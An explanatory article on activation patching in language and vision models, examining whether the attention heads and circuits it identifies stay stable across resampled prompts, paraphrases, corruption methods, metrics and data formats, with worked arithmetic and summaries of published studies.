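# Can explanations from activation patching be trusted across different kinds of data?

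## What activation patching measures and what it explains

Activation patching is a technique for finding out which parts of a neural network cause a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores the activation of an internal part, meaning the numbers that part produces. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, replacing the part's activation with the stored one. If the output changes, the part matters to how the network handles the difference between the two inputs. The technique is also called causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), a study of how language models keep track of entities, describes activation patching as one of the field's foundational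 techniques.

An activation patching study usually ends with a list of the model parts that produce a behaviour. The list depends on the inputs used in the study, often sentences that a program makes by filling names or numbers into a template. Anyone who wants to apply the result to other inputs, for example to monitor a model in use, has to assume that the same parts play the same role on those inputs.

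### Attention heads and a test sentence

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind present-day chatbots. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long row of numbers, for each token's position. This vector, called the residual stream, starts as a numerical code for the token, and every layer adds to it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the stream at any depth as the initial code plus the sum of what the layers so far have added. Two kinds of component add to the stream. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position available to it, takes information mainly from those with high weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Because the contributions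 add up, a researcher can swap the output of a single head without changing the other heads in that layer.

The standard test case is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes such sentences. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads each, 144 in all. Heads are usually labelled by layer and then number, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects.

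The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Wang and colleagues measured success by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 generated prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3 percent of the time. GPT-2 small is tiny compared with current models, but researchers still use it as a test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies the same task, partly because new findings can be compared with earlier work.

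### Three runs and a score

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs of the model. In the clean run, the researcher uses a prompt that produces the behaviour and stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a matched prompt with the relevant information changed, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is now "John". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt with one component's activation replaced with its value from the clean run.

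Some invented numbers make the arithmetic plain. Suppose the logit difference, always "Mary" minus "John", is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. Restoring one head brings it to 0. The whole gap is 6 and the patch has closed 3 of it, so the head recovers half:

(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.5

Zhang and Nanda scale their effects this way, so 0 means no better than the corrupted run and 1 means full recovery. The 0.5 in the example could mean that the head carried half of the information about who gave the drink. It could also mean that the patch damaged the model until it preferred neither name, since that gives a logit difference of 0 too. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the two answers' logits separately.

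A patching effect also reflects only what differs between the two prompts. Both shop sentences are in English and both call for a name, so a head that tracks either fact has nearly the same activation in both runs and scores near zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that treat the two politicians differently but misses those that establish that the answer should be a country. Using a different corrupted prompt would reveal other components.

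Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, put the effect as a formula. Let e be a component, x the clean prompt and x_corr the corrupted one. M_e(x) is the activation of e on x, and Y(x, m) is the output score when the model runs on x with the activation of e set to m. Then, for one pair of prompts,

S(e, x, x_corr) = Y(x, M_e(x_corr)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

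Researchers usually want the average of S over all the pairs that exhibit the behaviour, but they cannot run every pair, so they take the mean over a dataset. Two of the formula's three arguments are data. From this, Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's importance is a random variable that depends on how someone samples the prompts and builds the corruptions, rather than a fixed property of the component.

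Their formula inserts a corrupted activation into the clean run, so a head that helps gets a negative score. The worked example did the opposite, restoring a clean activation in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring tests whether a component is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting tests whether it is necessary to keep it. If the output needs both A and B, restoring A alone does not bring the behaviour back, because B is still corrupted, but inserting a corrupted A breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one works, and corrupting only one does no harm.

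The either-or case occurs in real models. Wang and colleagues found three heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. When they removed all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. Two studies can therefore identify different heads from the same prompts if one patches by restoring and the other by inserting. Comparisons between kinds of data must keep the patching direction fixed, or a difference in results may come from the direction rather than the data.

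### From scores to a circuit

To produce a list of heads, the researcher scores every head on every pair of prompts, averages each head's scores, and selects heads based on those averages. Zhang and Nanda did this for the indirect-object task with 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its average effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. Wang and colleagues had already named every head that Zhang and Nanda detected, but the sweep was far from complete, finding only one of the three name-copying heads when logit difference was the measure. Zhang and Nanda concluded that the original result had needed both extensive inspection by hand and a finer form of patching.

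Researchers have to choose a cut-off for selecting heads. A head whose average effect is just below the cut-off on one dataset and just above it on another will be selected only on the second, even though its effect has hardly changed. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues treat the selected set as a product of both the model and the procedure.

Wang and colleagues introduced a finer form of patching called path patching. Patching a head's output normally affects everything downstream of it, while path patching changes only what one component passes to another, along a connection called an edge. Many later studies score edges instead of heads. A model has far more edges than heads, and exact patching takes separate runs for each edge, so these studies mostly use attribution patching, a fast estimate from gradients. Results about edges do not translate directly into results about heads, because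 two sets of edges can touch all the same heads and still have few edges in common.

A circuit is a small set of heads or edges that together carry out a behaviour. The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed contains 26 heads in seven classes. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left.

| Class of heads | Role in the account of Wang and colleagues |
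|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and mark the name as a repeat |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the position after it |
| Induction heads | Detect the repeat by another route, from what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads | Pass on the signal about the repeat and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
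| Negative name mover heads | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying when the name movers are missing |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues knocked out every head outside it, replacing each head's activation with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They left the MLPs alone. A circuit's faithfulness is how close its performance comes to the full model's. Here the logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the full model's performance.

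More than one circuit can be highly faithful to the same model. A smaller set of heads, without the backup and negative heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the larger circuit did. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. The two did behave alike when heads were removed at random, but a search for the worst case found removals after which they differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original effect. The heads in these removals usually formed no recognisable group. The best-known circuit in the field is therefore incomplete by its discoverers' own test.

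### What a list of heads lacks

Philosophers of science describe a mechanism as entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend this account to interpretability researchers. A list of attention heads gives the entities but not what each one does or how they depend on one another. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat working out what components do and working out how they depend on one another as two separate steps beyond patching, because the same effect of an intervention may fit several accounts of what the component does.

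Wang and colleagues took these further steps for the name movers. They found that these heads gave the indirect object an average attention weight of 0.59. They also used the heads' weights to check whether the heads copy names in general. The name a head read was among its top five outputs more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. When they patched the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers, the name movers attended more to "John". This last result shows a relation between two classes of heads, which a ranking of single heads does not include.

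A head can be important to a task without having the role that its importance suggests. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested heads in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one of them, Qwen, removing five heads damaged calculations with clock times far more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's own activation at the prompt's positions repaired 82 percent of the damage. Quirke then moved the heads' state from addition prompts into subtraction prompts. This raised the log-probability of the answer that addition would give by 1.209, but a control patch from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The patch carried general context, although the leading head's importance alone would have suggested that it encodes which operation to perform.

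An explanation also needs a range, the set of inputs it is meant to cover. In practice, the dataset determines this range. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who study circuits of heads and layers define a capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, and count a circuit as successful if it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda state plainly that patching supports no claims about behaviour outside the prompt distributions used.

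Wang and colleagues also tested their explanation on sentences slightly different from their original data. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating both names should cause errors. They added a short sentence, "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the part where John hands something over, so that both names occurred twice. The average logit difference dropped from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23 percent of the time, up from less than 1 percent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was only 0.4 percent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This result supports the explanation, which correctly predicted a failure on sentences that were not used to develop it. But when both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern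 absent from the original data, and Wang and colleagues say that they do not fully understand what happens in these sentences.

### How data can differ

Adding a sentence to the prompt is a mild change. The mildest is a fresh sample with new names and places in the same templates, followed by a new template or a paraphrase of the whole prompt. Larger changes include writing the prompt in another language, asking for the letter of a multiple-choice option instead of a name, and taking prompts from newspapers and novels instead of a generator. The largest change is presenting the same information as a table or a picture.

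Some of these changes alter the task as well as the format. To choose option B, the model must link a name to a letter, which the original sentence did not require, so one would expect some new heads even if the old ones worked exactly as before. A change in task cannot explain different heads when only the sample is new.

### The argument against relying on the explanation

The doubts so far combine into an argument with four steps. It is a reconstruction, and no one author puts it in these words.

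1. An explanation from activation patching names certain attention heads as the cause of a behaviour.
2. When the data change, patching names different heads.
3. If patching names different heads, then either the model uses a different mechanism on the new data, or patching has not identified the mechanism.
4. Therefore nobody can rely on the explanation for other kinds of data.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports that targeted selections over 32 questions covered 89 to 99 different heads, while random selections covered 175 to 186. The selected heads therefore varied from question to question, but the same ones recurred much more often than they would by chance. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies edges instead of heads, and analyses each template separately on the grounds that different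 templates activate distinct circuits.

The more important inference is from different heads to a different or unidentified mechanism. Mechanism here means the computation that produces the behaviour, and two sets of heads might carry out the same computation. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the components that implemented it changed. If that is common, the inference is not valid on its own, and one would have to compare the heads' roles, or test a circuit from one kind of data on another, before drawing any conclusion from the lists of heads.

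If the model switches mechanisms between kinds of data, the original explanation can still be correct for the kind it came from, and the mistake is applying it to other kinds. It would be more serious if patching never identified the mechanism, because then the explanation is in doubt even for the original sentences.

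## How much the identified heads vary when the kind of data stays the same

Suppose a researcher lists the ten heads that matter most for the shop sentences in GPT-2 small, then repeats the work on multiple-choice questions and finds only five of the ten. The new format may explain only part of this change, because a second batch of shop sentences might have yielded only seven. The researcher would need to test a second batch to tell how much of the change is due to the format.

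Two lists of identified heads can differ for several reasons even when the kind of data is the same. A head may have a larger effect on some prompts than on others. Many studies estimate effects from gradients instead of patching every component, which adds errors. Heads that score close to the cut-off can appear in one list but not the other. Researchers also differ in how they corrupt prompts and score the output.

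### Measuring the overlap between two lists

The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of components on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten heads that share seven contain 13 different heads between them, so the index is 7/13, or 0.54. The index falls quickly as lists diverge, from 0.82 when they share nine heads out of ten to 0.67 when they share eight. For lists of equal length, an index of 0.5 means that two-thirds of each list is also on the other.

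Some overlap arises by chance. Two random lists of ten from GPT-2 small's 144 heads share 10 × 10 / 144 heads on average, or 0.7 of a head, and their average Jaccard index is about 0.04. This chance level rises with the length of the lists, to about 0.10 for lists of 26 heads, the size of the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed, and to 0.33 for lists that each contain half of all the heads. It is practically zero for short lists of edges, because Méloux and colleagues count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small and two random lists of 20 would almost never share one. An index of 0.3 could therefore be pure chance for long lists of heads but would be far above chance for short lists of edges.

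### Effects differ from prompt to prompt

Exact patching of a single pair of prompts gives the same number every time, so any variation across a dataset comes from the prompts and their corruptions.

Méloux and colleagues measured this variation for the edges of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and the greater-than task. In the greater-than task, the model reads that something began in, say, 1732 and has to complete the end year so that it is later. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half the mean. Part of this spread may come from mixing sentence templates, if different templates activate distinct circuits, as *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* assumes.

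The evidence from exact effects covers only one small model because computing them takes so many runs. Méloux and colleagues count two runs of the model per edge for each prompt, or about 65,000 runs per prompt for GPT-2 small. Scoring all the heads takes only one clean run, one corrupted run and 144 patched runs per prompt.

A spread of this size can reverse the ranking of two heads. In an invented example, the heads have true mean effects of 0.30 and 0.28, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.15 across prompts. Averaged over 100 prompts, each mean has a standard error of 0.15/√100, or 0.015. If the two averages vary independently, their difference has a standard error of √2 × 0.015, or 0.021. This is slightly larger than the true difference of 0.02, so the weaker head ranks higher in about 17 percent of samples. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference drops to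 0.0067, and the weaker head ranks higher in about 0.1 percent of samples.

In practice, both heads' scores come from the same prompts, so their average effects are not independent. If prompts that raise one head's effect also tend to raise the other's, some of the noise cancels in the comparison between them. At a correlation of 0.5, the heads swap ranks in about 9 percent of samples of 100 prompts. When heads stand in for each other, one might have a larger effect where the other has a smaller one. At a correlation of −0.5, they swap ranks in 22 percent of samples.

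A swap changes the list only if the cut-off lies between the two heads. If the cut-off is 0.29 and the averages over 100 prompts are again independent, each head has a 25 percent chance of landing on the wrong side, and about 44 percent of samples give a list that is wrong about at least one of them. With 1,000 prompts, that share falls to about 3.5 percent. A third head with a mean effect of 0.60 and the same standard deviation would almost never fall below the cut-off. Sampling noise replaces heads near the cut-off and leaves the strongest ones in place, so it is a poor explanation if the strongest heads disappear when the data change. The Jaccard index cannot distinguish these cases because it counts losing the first head on the list the same as losing the last.

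### The error that gradients add

Attribution patching estimates the results of patched runs without performing them. It measures how fast the output score changes when the component's activation changes slightly, then multiplies this slope by the full difference between the original and patched activations. The estimate is exact if the score changes linearly with the activation. But if the score is the square of the activation, and the patch moves the activation from 1 to 2, the true effect is 4 − 1 = 3. The slope at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 1 = 2, a third too low.

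Méloux and colleagues compared such estimates with exact effects. EAP, the version of attribution patching that scores edges, generally gave smaller effects than exact patching, but they varied more relative to their size. The standard deviation was often larger than the mean. If the two heads in the ranking example had a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.15, they would swap ranks in about 32 percent of samples of 100 prompts, and the researcher would need 400 prompts to bring that back down to 17 percent.

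The source of the error is the subject of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write the true effect as the estimate plus a correction and a smaller remainder:

true effect = estimate + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score, which describes how the slope changes. In the example with the square, H is 2 and δ is 1, so the correction is 1, exactly the missing amount. The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, which is 0.5 in this example. A score near 1 means the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

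Zhang and Wang show that most of the error in the gradient estimate comes from how the rest of the network responds to the patch, so correcting for the curvature of the patched component alone does not work. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with only the component's curvature gave errors above 750 percent, worse than no correction. Calculating the curvature term for the whole network takes about three times as much computation as the plain gradient estimate. When Zhang and Wang split the patch into five smaller steps and corrected each one, the error on Llama-3.1-8B fell by up to 82 percent. Corrected scores also recovered known heads better on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks.

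Collecting more prompts does not replace this correction. A larger sample averages out errors whose sign varies between prompts, but not errors that have the same sign on every prompt, so two large samples can agree almost perfectly on a list of heads that differs from the one exact patching would have produced.

### Circuits from resampled data

In their main experiment, Méloux and colleagues studied how these sources combine. They used GPT-2 small, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, and a version of Llama-3.2-1B trained further to follow instructions. They added a third task to the two above, subject–verb agreement, in which the model has to choose the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun. They found circuits with EAP-IG, which averages the slope over several points between the clean and the corrupted input.

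For the bootstrap, they built each new dataset by drawing prompts at random from the original, putting each one back before the next draw, until the two were the same size. Each new dataset repeats some prompts and leaves out about 37 percent of the originals. They found a circuit from each of 100 such datasets and compared the circuits in pairs. Separately, they generated new datasets from the same source and paraphrased the prompts for two of the three tasks.

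The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 across new datasets and 0.799 across paraphrases. The bootstrap figure is well below the 0.8 that they tentatively suggest as a minimum for reporting a circuit as stable. The index varied widely between models and tasks. In the table below, the number in brackets is the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit's prediction differs from the full model's.

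| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.67 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.03) | 0.89 (0.01) |
| Llama base, indirect object | 0.39 (0.66) | 0.86 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.16) |
| Llama instruct, indirect object | 0.34 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.22) | 0.74 (0.18) |
| Llama base, greater-than | 0.42 (0.21) | 0.74 (0.24) | 0.64 (0.22) |
| Llama instruct, greater-than | 0.33 (0.21) | 0.51 (0.18) | 0.85 (0.17) |
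| GPT-2 small, verb agreement | 1.00 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.06) | – |
| Llama base, verb agreement | 0.66 (0.80) | 0.80 (0.77) | – |
| Llama instruct, verb agreement | 0.69 (0.75) | 0.77 (0.74) | – |

GPT-2 small's perfect 1.00 on verb agreement means little, because its circuit for that task was a single edge under nearly every setting tested, and one-edge circuits can only match completely or not at all. Excluding that task, GPT-2 small was more stable than either Llama model. Méloux and colleagues take this as a sign that reliable circuits are harder to find in larger models, but two closely related models are weak evidence for a trend.

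For GPT-2 small, the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes clustered around more than one value. The procedure may have been switching between distinct circuits that fit the data about equally well. This would be a case of non-identifiability, in which several explanations fit all the evidence and more data would not help decide between them. A few edges close to the cut-off could produce the same pattern, and Méloux and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They also note that some of the overall instability could be finite-sample noise or estimation error that better methods would remove.

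### Why paraphrasing moved circuits less than resampling

Surprisingly, rewording the prompts changed the circuits less than drawing a new sample of prompts from the same dataset. Méloux and colleagues suggest that individual edges vary with the sample, while the general mechanism is somewhat more robust to changes in the prompts. If so, an explanation found with one wording may still apply to another.

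The three averages do not cover the same tasks, because there were no paraphrases for verb agreement. But the gap is wider on the five combinations that all three share, with averages of about 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases.

A better reason for doubt is that the bootstrap is meant to imitate fresh sampling. Averages over two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as averages over two new datasets of the same size and kind, so the first two columns of the table should be similar, but they are far apart. The circuit errors also differ. For the base Llama model on the indirect-object task, the error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on new datasets. Repeating some prompts and omitting others should not make a circuit that much worse. The dataset behind the bootstrap probably differed from the new ones in some other way, such as its size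 or how the prompts were corrupted, which could also explain the gap in stability.

Paraphrasing may also have had a built-in advantage over bootstrapping. If a paraphrase keeps the names and places of the original prompt, a head that has an unusually large effect for one pair of names will have it in both versions, so that part of the variation drops out when the two datasets are compared. A bootstrap sample changes the mix of names but keeps the wording, so the two procedures measure different things.

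The paraphrase result still shows that a circuit can stay largely the same when prompts are reworded, with an overlap of 0.89 for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. But showing that wording matters less than sampling would require bootstrapping the same datasets used in the paraphrase comparison.

### Unstable circuits that were also poor

Some of the least stable circuits in this experiment were also poor explanations of the model. On the indirect-object task, the methods that Méloux and colleagues tried on the instruction-tuned Llama found circuits of only 3 to 12 edges, which disagreed with the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts. Replacing one edge in a seven-edge circuit lowers its Jaccard index with the original from 1 to 0.75. Low overlap between such small, inaccurate circuits is weak evidence about how stable a good circuit would be.

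More stable circuits do not always perform better. On the greater-than task, Llama circuits had overlaps of 0.33 to 0.42 and errors of about 0.21. On verb agreement, they were twice as stable, but their errors were much higher, at 0.75 to 0.80.

Even a low error is weak evidence for these small circuits. Five of the seven settings that Méloux and colleagues compared used corrupted activations for everything outside the circuit. For the instruction-tuned Llama on the greater-than task, these five settings gave circuits of 10 to 23 edges, whose overlap with a common reference circuit ranged from 0.086 to 0.571. All five had an error of 0.20, and a second measure, which compares the full output probabilities, also agreed to two digits. On the indirect-object task, the same five settings again gave identical scores, with an error of 0.69. The circuits may have been equally good, but the scores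 would also be identical if circuits this small contributed almost nothing and the corrupted activations determined the output. In that case, the identical scores would not show that the circuits explain the model equally well, because the score would not depend on which edges they contained.

All of these results are about edges, on three tasks with simple rules. Heads may well vary less, since circuits with few edges in common can still include the same heads. Méloux and colleagues also note that their index gives every edge equal weight, so changes in peripheral edges could hide a stable core. Their edge counts suggest there is such a core. When they varied several settings at once for GPT-2 small on the greater-than task, 330 circuits together used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. About half of those edges appeared in fewer than 10 percent of the circuits, while the most common one appeared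 in 91.5 percent. Three of the four most common edges connected MLPs to each other or to the output, so a list of attention heads would not have included them.

### Corruption and metric

A larger sample does not reduce differences caused by the design of the experiment. Zhang and Nanda studied two ways of corrupting a prompt. One, token replacement, swaps a key word for a similar one, as in the shop sentences. The other adds random noise to the model's numerical code for the key word, with a standard deviation three times that of the codes.

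On the indirect-object task, with the same model and distribution of clean prompts, the two corruptions led to different lists of heads under every metric, but the size of the difference depended on the metric. With logit difference, replacement found seven heads in the main classes and noise found eight. Based on the counts by class, these lists could differ by as few as one head. With the probability of the right answer, replacement found six and noise found seven, counting one head with the wrong sign. These lists could share at most four heads, so their Jaccard index is at most 0.44.

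The head with the wrong sign is 0.10. Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by marking the repeated name, but under noise it seemed to hurt performance. Zhang and Nanda checked where the head attended and found that its usual pattern had largely disappeared. The head is in the first layer and takes the noisy code directly as input, and they suspected that the noise breaks the mechanism that patching is supposed to reveal. They concluded that noise pushes the model outside the range of inputs it normally handles, and they recommended replacement instead.

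Other tasks gave similar results. On the greater-than task and on completing Python documentation, noise could make the localisation very erratic. MLPs were also patched in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small, while the model recalled facts such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak under replacement, which barely stood out. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, however, replacement produced sharper peaks than noise.

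The amount of noise also affects how much the circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues repeated their search in GPT-2 small at nine noise levels from 0.01 to 5, and the overlap between circuits varied most at about 0.2. They treat each level as a different experimental question, since the components that respond to a slight disturbance may not be the ones that respond to a large one.

Comparisons between kinds of data should keep the corruption and the metric fixed, but this is difficult in practice. Swapping one name for another in a sentence has no exact counterpart in a photograph, and in a multiple-choice question the answer letters can be swapped as well as the names. A study that moves between such formats has to change the corruption along with the data, and some of the difference in results may come from that change.

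### Heads selected on arithmetic problems

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (August 2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 24 layers of 14 heads each, on 32 short arithmetic word problems. The clean prompt led the model to reason step by step before answering, while the corrupted prompt asked for the answer directly. The researchers patched each head's output at every word of the reasoning into the corrupted run, at the point just before the answer. They then grouped the words by part of speech, kept the three best heads for each group, and merged the results into one list per problem.

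Each list had about 12 heads, and some heads appeared on far more lists than others. When the researchers ranked heads by how close the patched output came to the clean one, head 14.10 appeared on 21 of the 32 lists, while the average selected head appeared on about four.

Each of these lists comes from a single problem, so they are better evidence of variation from prompt to prompt than of how stable an average over many problems would be. They are more informative about the choice of metric. For each problem, the researchers made a second list from the same patching runs, changing only the score. This time they ranked the heads by how far each one restored the model's preference for the correct answer over its closest rival. The two lists had a mean Jaccard index of 0.56.

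Taking the reasoning from a different problem changed the lists somewhat more. With the metric held fixed, the overlap with the original lists was 0.41 or 0.44, depending on the metric. When both the metric and the source problem changed, it was 0.35 to 0.37. As a control, the researchers patched in random numbers and selected heads in the same two ways. Those two lists overlapped by only 0.075, so the real lists are clearly not arbitrary. The two metrics agreed better on layers than on heads, with an overlap of 0.70 when the researchers compared only which layers the selected heads were in. An explanation that places a computation in the middle layers would therefore hold up better under a change of metric than one that lists exact heads.

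To check whether the selected heads matter, the researchers set them to zero. The model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning fell from 66 percent to 0, compared with 37.5 percent when they removed the same number of heads at random. But removing the heads that the first metric chose in the random-number control lowered accuracy nearly as much, to 12.5 percent, or four problems out of 32. Those heads had an overlap of only about 0.1 with the real selection. Two nearly separate sets of heads can therefore both look essential by this test, at least in a model this small and with so few problems.

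### Circuits for one class of image

Circuits in image models also vary between samples. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. For each class of object, such as a breed of dog, they took 128 images that the model classified correctly. To corrupt each image, they cut out the object and filled the gap with plausible background. They then patched edges one at a time and discarded those whose removal made little difference. This avoids the error that attribution patching introduces by using gradients to approximate the effect of each patch.

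Circuits found for the same class from different samples of images had Jaccard indices of 0.6 to 0.8, again measured on edges rather than heads. Żukowska and colleagues attribute the differences to real redundancy in the model, where several partly overlapping circuits can do the same job. Their procedure would turn such redundancy into instability. If either of two edges is enough, discarding one has no effect, but the other then becomes indispensable. Which edge is kept can depend on the order of the tests or on small differences between the samples.

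Sampling noise near the cut-off could also produce overlaps of this size. If so, the circuits should converge as the number of images grows and the noise fades. If the cause is redundancy, and which edge is kept depends on near-ties, the differences could persist in much larger samples.

Whichever explanation is right, the repeated circuits provide a baseline for comparing classes. Circuits for the same class were distinctly more alike than circuits for different classes. Among different classes, the circuit for one breed of corgi shared many more edges with that for another breed of corgi than with that for a revolver. This supports a real difference between classes, even though no circuit came out the same twice.

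## What changes when wording, language or answer format changes

A language model should continue "The key to the cabinet", "The key that the men like" and "The key" with "is" rather than "are". A person would treat all three as one task, subject–verb agreement, and apply the same rule. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether language models use the same parts for all three. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing changed circuits only moderately, but later work has found templates for a single task whose circuits share almost nothing.

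### Agreement templates with separate circuits

An effect averaged over prompts from several templates cannot show whether each template relies on its own edges, so *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds a separate circuit for each prompt. The researchers took 1,000 prompts for a task from a mix of templates, scored every edge on each prompt, and kept the top-scoring edges as that prompt's circuit. All circuits for a task were the same size, large enough that the average gap between the circuit's effect and the full model's was under 20 percent.

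For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clearly separate groups. Circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. The overlap within groups is the baseline for this comparison, and because it is high, noise from single prompts cannot explain the gap between the groups.

Circuits also differed between templates on the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, and in Pythia-160M, which is about the same size as GPT-2 small. The indirect-object result for GPT-2 small is weaker evidence, because the circuits missed the 20 percent target even with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's total.

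The study's 15 agreement templates differ in more than wording. In nine of them, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", other words separate the subject from the missing verb, so the model has to carry the information that the subject is plural to the end of the prompt. In the other six, such as "The teachers the parent" (as in "The teachers the parent knows"), the subject of the missing verb is the last word, so the model doesn't have to carry information about it forward. This could explain the difference between the two groups, though the researchers did not test it.

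They did test whether the circuits for these two prompts are interchangeable. The circuits have 712 and 754 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.126, so they share 164 edges, compared with about 17 for two random circuits of these sizes. In the table below, the score is the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones.

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
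|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

The last figure shows that the borrowed circuit does not transfer. The researchers draw a stronger conclusion, that the circuit pushes the model towards the wrong verb. But during this test, every edge outside the circuit keeps its activation from the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which takes a plural verb, so a circuit that carried no useful information would also leave the score below zero.

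In the other direction, the borrowed circuit kept most of the score, despite sharing less than a quarter of its edges with the prompt's own circuit. This is hard to explain by the subject's position alone, since a circuit from a prompt where no information has to move between positions should not be enough for a prompt that requires such movement. Two prompts are too few to settle whether position alone is the explanation.

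### A more stable way to score edges

Errors in the estimated scores can also make circuits differ. The study introduces an estimator called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP, which gives more repeatable circuits than EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. At each step they measure the edge's activation, a, and the slope, g, of the output score with respect to that activation. They combine the slopes differently:

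EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0) × (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_{K−1}) / K

CEAP score = g_0 (a_1 − a_0) + g_1 (a_2 − a_1) + … + g_{K−1} (a_K − a_{K−1})

EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, while CEAP weights each slope by how much the activation changed during that step. A steep slope therefore counts for little in CEAP if the activation barely changed.

An example adapted from the paper's proof shows how equal weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose the input moves in three steps. The first edge's activation rises by 1/3, 1 and 1/3, with slopes of 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, but EAP-IG multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of 2/3 and gets 10/9. The second edge's activation rises by 1 at every step with a constant slope of 1/3, so its true effect is 1, which both EAP-IG and CEAP compute correctly. EAP-IG therefore ranks the first edge higher, although its effect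 is a third smaller. CEAP gets 2/3 for the first edge, so it ranks the two correctly.

The researchers compared the methods on four real models, the largest with 2.8 billion parameters. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a dataset of about 10,000 and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped, one template at a time. CEAP circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG circuits did, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. The agreement templates split into the same two groups in circuits found with CEAP, so the errors that CEAP removes cannot explain the split.

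### Whether one circuit can cover a task

The number of possible templates for a task is unlimited, so a researcher can test only some of them. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. Someone who edits a circuit to change a model's behaviour therefore cannot be sure how the model will behave on untested templates.

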